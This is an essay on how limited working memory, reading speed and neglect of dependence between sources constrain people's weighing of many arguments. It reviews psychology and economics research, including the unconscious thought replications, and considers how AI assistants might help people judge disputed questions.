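# Human limits in evaluating large volumes of argument, and what they imply for AI epistemic assistance

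## What weighing many arguments requires

Weighing arguments means working out how much the reasons for and against a claim should change a person's confidence in it. Jurors, doctors and voters do this, as does anyone who reads up on a disputed question. People can hold only a few things in mind at once (psychologists usually put the number at about four), which seems to make weighing many arguments very hard. Chatbots can now write relevant arguments for any side faster than anyone can read them. They might also help people sort through those arguments, but how much they can help depends on which parts of weighing arguments people find hard.

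### An evening's reading

Suppose a reader has one free evening and a hundred thousand words of argument about whether a chemical in the town's water lowers children's test scores. That is the length of a fair-sized book, and a single controversy can produce more. One public debate on the origin of COVID-19 ran for about fifteen hours, which is well over a hundred thousand words at normal speaking speed.

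Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average speed for silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, well below the 300 that textbooks had repeated for decades. At 238, the hundred thousand words take seven hours, and someone who reads for four hours will get a bit over halfway. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need about five and a half to nine and a half hours.

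And that is the speed for following a text, not for catching its mistakes. Some of the older reading tests that Brysbaert reviews come closer to evaluation, because they asked people to mark a word that spoiled the sense of each short paragraph. With text at primary-school level, students got through about 309 words a minute. With college-level text, one such test gave 212, and another gave 154 for students in 1928 and 130 for students in 1978. Tinker, the psychologist behind the easy version, complained that the hard versions mixed up speed with accuracy. That is a fair complaint if one wants to measure pure reading speed, but a person checking arguments faces exactly that mixture. At those rates the evening's reading takes between eight and thirteen hours. (Another psychologist, Carver, proposed separate reading "gears", with 200 words a minute for learning and 138 for memorizing. Brysbaert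 found no evidence for distinct gears beyond the difference between reading and scanning, so those two numbers deserve less weight.)

### Five jobs

After reading the arguments, a person still has to judge them. This involves at least five tasks, which differ considerably in how hard they are and how easily a person could delegate them.

The reader has to understand each argument, which often means rebuilding it. In informal logic, the study of everyday reasoning, this is called "standardizing" an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes it as removing digressions and repetition, turning rhetorical questions into plain claims, clarifying vague terms, and adding whatever the arguer left unsaid. In one of its examples, a Humane Society co-ordinator supported prison for the organizer of dog fights because the usual minor penalties would not deter. That argument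 needs two more premises, that penalties ought to deter and that prison deters better. Somebody who thinks punishment is for restitution will reject the first premise, which the text never states.

Someone also has to check the premises, for example whether test scores in the town fell, and whether anyone measured the chemical or only guessed at it. Much of this is legwork that a competent fact-checker could do without caring about the larger question.

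Even true premises may fail to support the conclusion. *Are There Methods of Informal Logic?* uses the term "illative evaluation" for judging the step from premises to conclusion on the assumption that the premises are acceptable, though *informal logic* writers disagree about terminology. Scores may have fallen because the school lost half its teachers that year, for example, and not because of the chemical. The reader also has to see how the premises fit together. Linked premises support the conclusion only in combination. For example, "the murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer" fails without the unstated premise that George is weak. Convergent premises each give a separate reason, so the others still count when one fails. A reader who confuses the two structures will either reject a good case because one reason failed or keep defending an argument that has lost a premise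 it needs.

The fourth job is to see how an argument depends on other arguments. If a health agency's warning, a newspaper investigation and an economist's estimate of lost earnings all rely on one survey of one school, the reader has closer to one reason to worry about the water than three.

Finally, the reader has to combine everything into a judgment. Few disputed questions are settled by a conclusive proof. More often the case is what informal logicians call conductive, meaning that it rests on several reasons, none of which is decisive alone. For example, a witness, a ballistics report and a threatening e-mail can together make a murder charge credible.

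To use invented but plausible numbers, suppose the hundred thousand words contain 200 arguments of 500 words each. Checking each argument for five minutes would add nearly seventeen hours to the seven hours of reading. The 200 arguments also form 19,900 pairs, and taking ten seconds per pair to ask whether the two share a source would add another 55 hours. In practice, people look for a common source only when something makes them suspicious, so it matters a great deal whether they get suspicious at the right moments.

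### The arithmetic of combining

Probability theory describes the combining step exactly and shows why dependence matters so much. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a survey finds low test scores in a town with the chemical, and such a finding would occur 60% of the time if the chemical does harm and 40% of the time if it doesn't (towns with old pipes tend to be poor, and poverty lowers scores anyway). The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5.

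The strength of evidence depends on the ratio of how likely it is if the claim is true to how likely it is if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a prosecutor who points out that a child rocks back and forth, and that only 3% of children who have not been abused do so. If 3% of abused children also rock, the ratio is one and the rocking is no evidence of abuse. Similarly, if a chatbot can write an equally plausible case for a claim whether or not the claim is true, the existence of a plausible case has a ratio close to one and is little evidence for the claim, however persuasive the case feels. The reader gets better evidence by checking the case, and the odds change with what the reader finds.

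The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, a rule that Mortera and Dawid (2008) present for use in court in *Probability and evidence*. If the prior odds are even, one argument with a ratio of 1.5 raises them to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Twelve independent arguments of that strength multiply the odds by 1.5 twelve times, to about 130 to 1, or more than 99%, so a dozen weak arguments can amount to near-certainty. If five of the twelve point the other way with equal force, they cancel five of the other seven, and the odds are only 2.25 to 1.

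The arithmetic is simple enough to do with pencil and paper. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. An argument with a ratio of 1.5 is worth about 0.58 bits, where one bit doubles the odds, and the reader adds the bits for a claim and subtracts the bits against it.

The trouble is the word "independent". Strictly, once a reader has taken one argument into account, the ratio for the next has to be conditional on it. The question becomes how much more probable the newspaper investigation is if the chemical does harm, *given that the survey already exists*. If the newspaper simply repeats the survey, its article was equally likely either way, its ratio is 1, and the odds don't move. Should all twelve arguments rest on the one survey, the reader ends the evening at 1.5 to 1, exactly where the first argument left things. In between lie the cases where the twelve arguments fall into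 clusters and each cluster repeats a single source:

| Separate sources behind the twelve arguments | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

The reader has the same twelve documents in every row. The reader may be unable to tell from their tone or quality which row is correct.

Treating related facts as independent has helped convict people in court. In 1964 a Los Angeles couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins, were accused of a robbery. The prosecutor had a mathematician multiply together the rarity of a bearded man, a man with a mustache, a blonde woman, a woman with a ponytail and so on, which gave a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would fit. The jury convicted them, but California's Supreme Court reversed the verdict, partly because beards and mustaches tend to go together. In Britain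 the pediatrician Roy Meadow squared a 1 in 8,543 chance of sudden infant death to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths in Sally Clark's family, ignoring the possibility that shared genes or a shared home environment linked the two brothers' deaths. Clark went to prison before an appeal court overturned her conviction. In both cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the multiplication was correct but the probabilities had not been shown to be independent.

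Dependence between arguments can also strengthen a case. Half a torn ticket in a suspect's pocket means little, and so does another half at the scene, until somebody sees that the edges match. A reader who treats every argument separately will miss this too, and so will one who applies a blanket discount for overlap, so the reader has to know which arguments are connected to which.

### Do people notice?

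Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this under very favorable conditions. Their participants, mostly students at Bonn, guessed how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more for accuracy. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group saw the raw estimates, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0, and only had to average them, which gives 7.75. The other group saw computer A's 12, but saw the other three estimates only after each had been averaged with A's, as 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows that 10.5 is halfway between 12 and another number can work out that the other number is 9. The participants knew exactly how the numbers were produced and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

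Many of them still averaged the four numbers they saw, which gave computer A five times the weight of any other computer and produced an answer of 9.88. On a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68, compared with 0.05 in the group with raw estimates. The medians don't show that most people either corrected fully for the overlap or hardly corrected at all.

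The follow-up experiments are more informative than the main result. Tripling the pay made people work longer on the problem but left the error at 0.65. Cutting the problem down to two computers and two messages brought the median error to zero. Keeping the two computers but sending more messages based on them, which gave people more to look at without changing the necessary arithmetic, raised it back to 0.25. When the same people alternated between the overlapping and raw versions, so that the difference stood out, the vast majority gave the rational answer. People could do the arithmetic but failed to notice that there was something to correct, and they failed more often as the number of items grew.

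Guessing at containers is very different from assessing arguments about drinking water, but most of the differences seem likely to make the problem worse in real cases. Real arguments don't come with a diagram of their sources, and two that share a source may look nothing alike. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found a similar result with verbal material in *The Illusion of Consensus*. In four experiments, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement behind it came from a single primary source as when it came from several independent ones.

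People can partly tell the difference, though. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* describes two experiments in a mock social media feed that compared one source repeating itself with several independent sources. After a few posts, participants weighted the two about equally, but as posts accumulated, they gave more weight to the independent sources. This is only somewhat encouraging, because one source repeating itself is the easiest kind of dependence to spot. Dependence is much harder to notice when twelve differently worded reports rely on the same survey and cite it only in their footnotes.

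### Conscious reasoning, implicit processing and assistance

How a person could weigh arguments better depends partly on whether they are using conscious reasoning or implicit processing. Conscious reasoning is deliberate, step-by-step thought that a person can report, such as listing twelve arguments and checking whether each pair shares a source. It depends on working memory, which holds the few items a person can keep active and manipulate at once. Implicit processing shapes judgment without the person deliberately doing it or being able to report it fully. For example, a reader may finish a report with a strong sense that the case is weak but be unable to say why until later, if ever.

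The everyday phrase for this is "gut feeling", which covers two different things. The essay *Two guts* distinguishes the snap gut, a split-second first impression, from the reflective gut, the sense of what to do that remains after long thought, a good deal of explicit reasoning and a night's sleep. Anyone who claims that implicit processing can weigh a large body of argument presumably means the reflective gut, since a snap impression of a hundred thousand words one hasn't read is not worth much.

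Epistemic assistance is help, here mainly from AI, in forming accurate beliefs and sound judgments, as opposed to help in getting a task done. Helping someone work out whether the water company has done anything wrong is epistemic assistance, but drafting their letter to the company is not. The most common form today is a chatbot conversation in which someone thinks a question through. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, worry that such conversations may lead people to hand over to the system the whole process of forming and upholding a belief, and then act on the result. Another form attaches context to what people are already reading. Community Notes, which adds explanatory notes to social media posts, is the best-known of what Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call crowdsourced context systems. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research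 organization Forethought, proposes using AI to provide notes of this kind anywhere on the internet, along with tools that highlight persuasive rhetoric or trace a claim back to its origin. AI forecasting services combine the evidence themselves and give the user a probability.

These forms of help take over different parts of the user's work. A note on a misleading post checks a premise, a provenance tool searches for dependencies, and a forecast may spare the user from reading any arguments. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) called for experiments on which arguments, and which ways of breaking them up, help people reach the truth. People who think about the problem expect quite different answers, depending on what they think the human bottleneck is.

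One view is that people can properly assess only what they can consciously hold and relate in working memory, so past a fairly low number, further arguments do them little good. Others think that much of the weighing happens implicitly, and that the considered judgment of someone who has read widely can reflect far more arguments than they could list. A third group argues that a person of ordinary capacity can evaluate an enormous case if a good procedure divides it into pieces small enough to judge. Still others hold that people should mostly stop trying to weigh the arguments themselves and focus on deciding which sources deserve their trust.

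## The view that conscious reasoning sets the limit

On the most restrictive of these views, assessing arguments means comparing them with each other, so someone who has read two hundred arguments about the town's water has properly weighed only a handful. The others may have left an impression, but the reader never compared them.

### Seven items, or four

The best-known number in this area comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), though much of that article concerns something simpler than reasoning. Miller reviewed experiments in which people heard a tone and had to identify it from a known set. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, equivalent to identifying one of six tones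 without error. People could identify about five levels of loudness and four of saltiness.

The popular figure of seven is roughly the number of items people can repeat back from a list, which Miller also discussed. It overstates how much people can work with, because they rehearse the list under their breath and group its items. The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in a 2001 review that the number is closer to four when experimenters prevent rehearsal and grouping. A later summary, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives three to five meaningful items for young adults. In a 2009 experiment by Chen and Cowan, people who kept repeating the word "the" so that they couldn't rehearse remembered about three units, whether each unit was a single word or a pair they had already learned to associate.

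A limit of four items is, by itself, weak evidence for the view. If the arguments are independent, a reader can take them one at a time, add each one's bits to a running total and then forget the argument. That requires keeping about two things in mind, the total and the current argument, so a person with a very small working memory could still get through two hundred arguments, given enough time.

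### Why interactions matter more than item counts

The running total stops working once arguments depend on each other, because the reader then needs to remember what went into it. Suppose test scores fell in the town with the chemical. That counts less against the chemical if the school also lost its teachers. But the lost teachers matter less if a neighboring town with clean water lost its teachers too and its scores held up. That comparison is of little use unless both towns used the same test. Even in this fairly ordinary dispute, the reader has to relate four things at once.

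In principle the problem grows very fast. Twelve independent considerations need twelve weights, but if every combination of the twelve could matter in its own way, the number of weights is 4,095. (Real disputes are much less tangled than that, since most pairs of considerations have nothing to do with each other.)

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring people's capacity by how complex a relation they can process, instead of counting items as earlier psychologists had. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, later tested where the limit lies. They asked participants to correctly complete sentences describing bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics. The participants were thirty academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all with experience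 of this kind of data.

The graphs showed statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. If icing changes the size of that difference, the interaction is three-way. To understand a four-way interaction, a person has to consider all four variables together.

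The experimenters compared one four-way interaction with two separate three-way interactions, using about as many words and bars in each case. Participants therefore had about the same amount to read, but they could work through the three-way interactions one at a time. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press summary of the experiment, quotes participants who said "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track."

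Halford's participants also became less confident as the problems got harder, so they could tell that they were struggling. People may not always notice this. Halford said in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving something out, and so make the wrong decision. Enke and Zimmermann's participants seem to have done something similar when they averaged overlapping estimates as if they were separate. Unlike Halford's participants, who were told which variables to relate, they had to spot the overlap themselves.

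An experiment with even simpler graphs suggests that people often miss relations well below the limit of four. In *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) showed people bar graphs for fifteen seconds and asked them to remember at least two interesting patterns. Some graphs had only four bars, which make six pairs, and each graph contained something absurd, such as a child who got shorter with age or a burger with fries that had fewer calories than the burger alone. The absurd meal was missed by 54% of viewers when the relevant bars stood apart and by 24% when the same bars were next to each other. Viewers had little time and had not been told to look for errors, so the result shows what people notice rather than what they could work out. It is still relevant to reading arguments, because a reader has to notice a connection before working out what it implies.

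The study tested thirty people on one kind of puzzle, which is a narrow basis for a general law. The experimenters also chose problems that people couldn't easily split up, so four is an estimate of how much people can relate in a single step. The experiment didn't measure how much they can get through in many steps over an evening.

### Ten bits per second

A much-discussed neuroscience paper, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), seems to make the limit even tighter. It estimates the information throughput of human behavior at about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion bits per second.

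Their main example is a typist copying a manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, which at five letters a word is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit on average, given the letters before it, rather than the five or six bits it would carry if dozens of keys were equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Meister gave The Transmitter an equivalent description, that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, since 1,000 is about two to the tenth power.

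To check that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded. In one record attempt, the player inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the player took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second.

Some of the estimates that Zheng and Meister collect are several times higher. Speech in 17 languages is estimated at 39 bits per second, reading at 28 to 45, and object recognition at 30 to 50. They reply that the speech figure ignores much of the redundancy in language, and that a factor of three or four hardly matters beside a hundred-million-fold gap. That is reasonable for their purposes, but a factor of four matters a lot to someone planning an evening's reading.

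The more serious problem is that the number measures only how many alternatives a person's behavior picks out per second, given a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder doesn't. A juror who hears three weeks of evidence and then votes to convict has expressed at most one bit. Somebody who gives a probability to the nearest percent expresses at most seven. These figures are the same whether the person thought deeply about the evidence or flipped a coin. Jiang also points out that a few words can call up a large body of knowledge that speaker and listener already share, so a small message can produce a rich understanding.

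Critics have mostly asked about unconscious processing. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Zheng and Meister had anticipated a similar objection and responded with the example of kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes. These kittens develop a somewhat different visual cortex, but they have learned only that lines fall within about 40 degrees of the possible 180, which amounts to about two bits. The example is a good response to the claim that the visual system unconsciously stores everything it sees, but it has little bearing on whether a person's judgment can absorb more arguments than the person can list.

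The strongest support their article gives this view is its evidence that people do one thing at a time. People who face two competing tasks have to finish with one before they can respond to the other, and even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the reason is "a deep mystery." If conscious thought works on one line of argument at a time, comparing many arguments takes many steps, however fast each step is.

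### Attention, clutter and minimal rationality

Philosophers and social scientists reached similar conclusions without measuring bits. In a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention," because information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. He thought designers who treated information as the scarce good would build systems that made things worse.

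In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman proposes a rule for reasoning: because mental resources are limited, people shouldn't clutter their minds with trivialities. Every belief has endless logical consequences, and a person who tried to draw them all would never do anything else. Harman also thought people were right to forget most of the evidence for what they believe and keep the conclusion.

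His argument against constant probabilistic updating bears directly on weighing arguments. To be ready for any combination of ten pieces of evidence, a person would need more than a thousand stored probabilities for each claim of interest, and for thirty pieces, more than a billion. Independence, where it holds, greatly reduces the number needed.

Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), asked what it would take to check whether one's beliefs are consistent by using a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. He imagined a computer that could check each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running since the Big Bang, it could not have finished the table for 138 independent beliefs. No finite creature can meet that standard, so Cherniak proposed a weaker one, on which a rational person makes some, but not all, of the appropriate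 inferences from their beliefs.

These arguments rule out an ideal that nobody would meet in practice. They don't show that the practical limit is close to four arguments, or to forty, and a supporter of the view still needs the experiments for that. Cherniak's best example points to a problem with recall instead. Smith knows that flames ignite gasoline and that a lit match has a flame, yet he holds a lit match over a gas tank to see whether it's empty. Two beliefs fit easily into anyone's working memory, but Smith failed to bring these two to mind together.

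### A model of limited capacity

*Getting the Picture*, by the economists Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), models this limit formally. In the model, a person can store any number of facts but can use only a fixed number of them, L, in a single step of thought. Each step can combine up to L facts into a conclusion, which the person can then use in place of those facts.

Their leading example is a Mr. Green, who must decide whether to sell an asset this year or next. The answer depends on his income in both years, the size of his gain, the rates and exemption of two taxes, and a rule that he pays whichever tax is larger. He knows all eleven relevant facts, and together they imply that waiting saves him $5,000, but hardly anyone could see that by looking at the list.

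Reaching a conclusion that rests on s facts takes at least (s − 1)/(L − 1) steps, rounded up, because each step shortens the list by at most L − 1. Mr. Green needs one step if he can use eleven facts at once, three if he can use five, and ten if he can use two. Someone who can combine four arguments at a time needs at least 67 steps to reach a verdict that rests on two hundred.

The formula assumes that the person has a concept for every useful intermediate conclusion and always picks the right next step, so its manageable total of sixty-seven steps is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that people can weigh only a handful of arguments. Suppose the reader combines the school survey with the newspaper investigation and remembers only "fairly strong evidence of harm." When the economist's estimate arrives, the reader can't tell that it relies on the same survey, and counts the survey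 again. A safe summary would have to include where the evidence came from and which test the school used. The more the remaining arguments depend on the earlier ones, the longer the summary has to be, until the reader can't hold it in mind either.

When exact reasoning takes too long, people in the model extrapolate. They accept a conclusion if it fits well enough with the few facts they have in mind, which leads to several predictable errors.

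The most relevant of these is a bias toward concentrated advantages. In one example, a buyer compares two suits on five attributes. One suit leads by eight points on a single attribute but trails by a total of nine points on the other four, so it is slightly worse overall. A buyer who can compare only two ratings at a time may pick it every time, because its lead shows up in one comparison and the other suit's advantages are spread over four. Something similar could happen with arguments. Suppose one argument favors the claim that the chemical does harm by 4 to 1, and five independent arguments each count against it by 1.5 to 1. Together the five are worth about 7.6 to 1, so the evidence favors no harm by nearly 2 to 1, but a reader who remembers only the best argument on each side will conclude the opposite.

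The model also predicts that people will hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. A person who can draw on four facts at a time can catch a contradiction among five beliefs by checking one against the other four. But if six beliefs conflict only when all six are taken together, the person may never notice.

First impressions can persist too. A voter who knows two good and two bad things about a politician may consider the good ones first, settle on "good egg", and then see the bad ones as minor flaws. To get this result, Akerlof and colleagues must also assume that a powerful summary, once formed, is hard to keep out of mind.

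The paper shows how one limit could explain many existing psychological findings, but it doesn't test the model on new data, and other theories predict some of the same errors. The paper is also deliberately neutral about whether the processing is conscious, so someone who thinks implicit processing does much of the weighing can accept the entire model and say that L is large outside awareness.

### Expertise and paper

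The usual reply is that experts handle far more than four items because they see many items as one familiar pattern, which psychologists call chunking. In a 1973 experiment, which Akerlof and colleagues describe, Chase and Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Experts placed about 16 of 20 pieces correctly and novices about 4 when the position came from a real game, but both groups placed only about 3 when the pieces were scattered at random. The experts' advantage apparently came from knowing a great many patterns, not from having better memory in general.

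Something similar surely happens with arguments. An epidemiologist who reads that towns with old pipes have low test scores will immediately think "confounding by poverty." That phrase covers the links from poverty to old pipes and to low scores, and the reason the raw comparison misleads. A beginner has to keep those pieces in mind separately and may be unable to hold them all long enough to reach the conclusion. So the limit is on how many units of knowledge a person can hold at once, and training can make each unit much larger.

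This defeats any version of the view that sets one number of arguments for everyone, but chunking can hide the relations between the things it combines. A person who thinks of speed as a single quantity can easily compare two speeds, but has to break speed back into distance and time to work out how it changes when a trip takes twice as long. Similarly, an expert who has filed a study under "confounded by poverty" may not notice that it compared equally poor towns. Halford and colleagues recruited people who were used to this kind of data, but even these participants did no better than chance on problems with five variables, because the problems forced them to keep every variable separate. Expertise may also help less in a controversy whose arguments depend on each other in an unusual way, just as it helps chess players less when the pieces are scattered.

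Writing helps in a different way, by storing partial results. Hardly anyone can multiply two six-digit numbers in their head, but most adults can do it on paper, where they can work on one pair of digits at a time. A reader can likewise list the arguments, note the source of each and come back to them the next day. In Akerlof's model, though, writing only adds storage, which is already unlimited, so it doesn't raise L. Someone with forty pages of notes still has to bring page 3 and page 31 to mind together to see that they conflict. Long multiplication works so well on paper because schoolchildren learn a procedure for choosing which two digits to look at next. Without a comparable procedure for arguments, notes will keep a reader from forgetting them but may not help much otherwise.

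Even if these replies are correct, a person can relate only so many things to each other in one step. How much this constrains the whole judgment depends on how well the question splits into parts and whether the person has the right concepts and enough time.

### What the view asks of an assistant

On this view, an AI system that answers a question about the water with forty well-written arguments has mostly made things worse. Simon made the same point about computers in 1971, when he wrote that a new information system relieves an organization's attention only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks," meaning that it takes in more information than it puts out.

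The assistant should therefore show fewer arguments and start with the decisive ones. A good starting point is a crux, a point that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. In the water case, the assistant might report that nearly all the arguments rely on three sources, and that the conclusion depends on whether the neighboring town used the same test. It should put arguments that depend on each other side by side, because Boger and Franconeri's viewers missed far more when the relevant bars were separated.

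Cutting the list to the few strongest arguments would be a mistake, though, when one side's case consists of many weak ones. An assistant that dropped each of twelve weak but independent arguments as minor would reproduce the bias toward concentrated advantages. It would do better to present the twelve as one item with their combined weight and let the reader expand it to see each argument.

Leading with the decisive arguments also gives the assistant a good deal of influence, because early impressions tend to stick. The assistant has to weigh all two hundred arguments itself to know which four are decisive. A reader who then checks those four carefully has still checked only the arguments the assistant chose to show.

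## The view that implicit processing does much of the weighing

A day after reading two hundred arguments about the town's water, a person might be able to list only a dozen and still have a firm sense of whether the chemical does harm. If people can weigh only the arguments they consciously reason through, that sense reflects a few real comparisons and many vague impressions. On a more optimistic view, it can reflect most of the two hundred, because people absorb and combine more reasons than they can consciously review.

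In its strong form, this view is that people decide complicated questions better if they stop attending to them for a while than if they deliberate. Large experiments have given this little support. The moderate form is that long exposure to a subject trains a judgment that deserves some trust, even when the person can't fully explain it. This is probably right, but only under conditions that many public controversies don't meet.

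### Thought without attention

The strong form of this view comes mostly from the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis. In *A Theory of Unconscious Thought*, Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006) define conscious thought as thinking about a task while attending to it, and unconscious thought as thinking about it while attending to something else. Suppose someone can't choose between Florida and Tuscany for a holiday, gives up, and a day later suddenly knows that it will be Tuscany. On their account, that person kept thinking about the choice unconsciously during that day.

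They argue that conscious and unconscious thought have opposite strengths. Conscious thought can follow exact rules, such as a rent limit of €600, but it takes in little information and gives too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. Unconscious thought takes in far more and weighs it more sensibly, but gives only rough estimates. It can't multiply 13 by 14, and it treats rents of €595 and €605 as practically the same. They conclude that people should think hard about simple purchases and leave complicated ones to the unconscious.

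Part of their case is that the senses take in far more data than consciousness handles, much the same gap that Zheng and Meister described. This gives the theory little support, because the amount of data entering the eyes does not measure how many reasons a mind can weigh.

An experiment on share prices, which Dijksterhuis and Nordgren also cite, is more relevant. Participants watched advertisements while the gains and losses of five imaginary shares, 75 pieces of information, appeared on the same screen. Afterward they had almost no idea what any share had returned on average, but they could tell which shares were best and worst. So people can apparently combine figures without trying to. However, they may have done this while the figures were on the screen, and the strong form of the view requires useful thinking to continue after the information is gone.

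### The four cars

Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues tested the theory in *On Making the Right Choice* (2006) by having people choose between four imaginary cars. In the complex version, participants read twelve facts about each car, such as whether it used little fuel. The best car had nine good features, two others had six, and the worst had three. In the simple version, participants read only four facts about each car. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others spent that time solving anagrams, knowing they would have to choose a car afterward.

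With four facts per car, the people who deliberated usually chose well. With twelve, the people who had solved anagrams did much better than those who deliberated. Rey, Goldstein and Perruchet (2009), in *Does unconscious thought improve complex decision making*, give the figures as 60% choosing the best car after anagrams and 25% after deliberation, the same rate as picking at random. But each group had only about twenty people, so the difference amounts to about seven people.

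Dijksterhuis and colleagues also questioned shoppers as they left a store and phoned them a few weeks later. At IKEA, where people mostly buy complicated things like furniture, those who had thought a lot about their purchase were less satisfied with it. This is weak evidence, because nobody assigned the shoppers to think more or less, and some may have thought longer about a sofa because none of the sofas was quite right.

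Other laboratories soon got conflicting results. Acker (2008), in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, repeated the car experiment with 98 Australian students. Those who deliberated distinguished the best car from the worst more clearly than those who were distracted, though the groups overlapped considerably. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, counted 55 published experiments, of which 25 favored distraction in some form, 26 found no significant difference and four favored deliberation. They found that in all but one of the studies favoring distraction, the deliberators had done no better than chance. This suggests that the effect reflects unusually poor deliberation more than good unconscious thought. When they made the choice more complex in their own experiments, deliberation led to better choices than distraction,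 the opposite of what the theory predicts.

### The 2015 replication

Supporters of the theory replied that the failed experiments had got details wrong, for example by distracting people with anagrams instead of word-search puzzles. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, therefore followed every condition the supporters had recommended. The participants were 399 first-year psychology students at the University of Amsterdam, where Dijksterhuis had found his original ones. The students saw 48 facts about four cars or four apartments, each for two and a half seconds. Every student made one choice after three minutes of word-search puzzles and another after deliberating. Half had to deliberate for three minutes, and the other half could stop when they liked.

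Participants picked the best option 61.9% of the time after a distracting puzzle and 58.2% of the time after deliberating, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses. The first was that distraction makes no difference. The second was that it helps about as much as it did in six earlier experiments by the theory's supporters, where 62% chose correctly after distraction and 31% after deliberation. The results were 7.83 times as probable under the first hypothesis. This is fairly good evidence against a large benefit, but weaker evidence against a very small one.

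Nieuwenstein and colleagues then pooled 61 results, including their own. On average, distraction had a small advantage of 0.15 standard deviations. Twelve of the results significantly favored distraction, all from relatively small studies. Small studies that favored deliberation were unusually rare, as one would expect if researchers had run such studies but never published them. When the team estimated the missing results and added them, the average advantage fell to 0.018 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

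In Scientific American's *Unconscious Thought Not So Smart after All*, Dijksterhuis conceded that past studies had used poor statistics. But he rejected the pooled analysis because it left out some experiments, and said that evidence for the effect was growing quickly. According to the article, only one of the excluded experiments had claimed to find the effect, so including them would probably not have made the pooled analysis support it. His objection also doesn't apply to the experiment with 399 students.

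In *A Case for Thinking Without Consciousness* (2016), Dijksterhuis and Strick put more emphasis on thinking that takes months or years, such as work on a scientific discovery. That is closer to how people form a view of a long controversy. Experiments with a few minutes of puzzles provide little evidence for or against unconscious thought over such long periods, so it remains possible but poorly supported.

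Distraction doesn't seem to help doctors either. Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, combined the studies in which clinicians and medical students judged real or realistic cases, and found no overall advantage for distraction. Experts did slightly worse after distraction, although Dijksterhuis had suggested they would gain the most, and novices did slightly better. Either difference could be due to chance.

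### People may decide while they read

Three minutes of deliberation didn't help the Amsterdam students, which is a little odd. Those who could stop when they liked thought for only 23 seconds on average, and the ones who thought longer were no more accurate. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that the students made up their minds while the facts were being presented, then either remembered their verdict or looked for reasons to support it.

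If so, the experiment is evidence against useful thinking after the reading, but the students may still have weighed the facts implicitly as they read. The students saw 48 facts in two minutes and found the best of four options about 60% of the time.

However, this result doesn't show that anyone combined all 48 facts, or even half of them. A student who took in only three random facts about each option, ignored the other 36, and picked the option with the most good ones, guessing when there was a tie, would be right about 59% of the time.

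The facts were also easy to combine, because each counted separately and a running score for each car was enough. Arguments that share a source are harder to combine, since the reader has to judge each one in light of the others. Doing so resembles following a rule more than forming a rough impression, and Dijksterhuis and Nordgren themselves hold that unconscious thought can't follow rules.

### Intuitions about reasons

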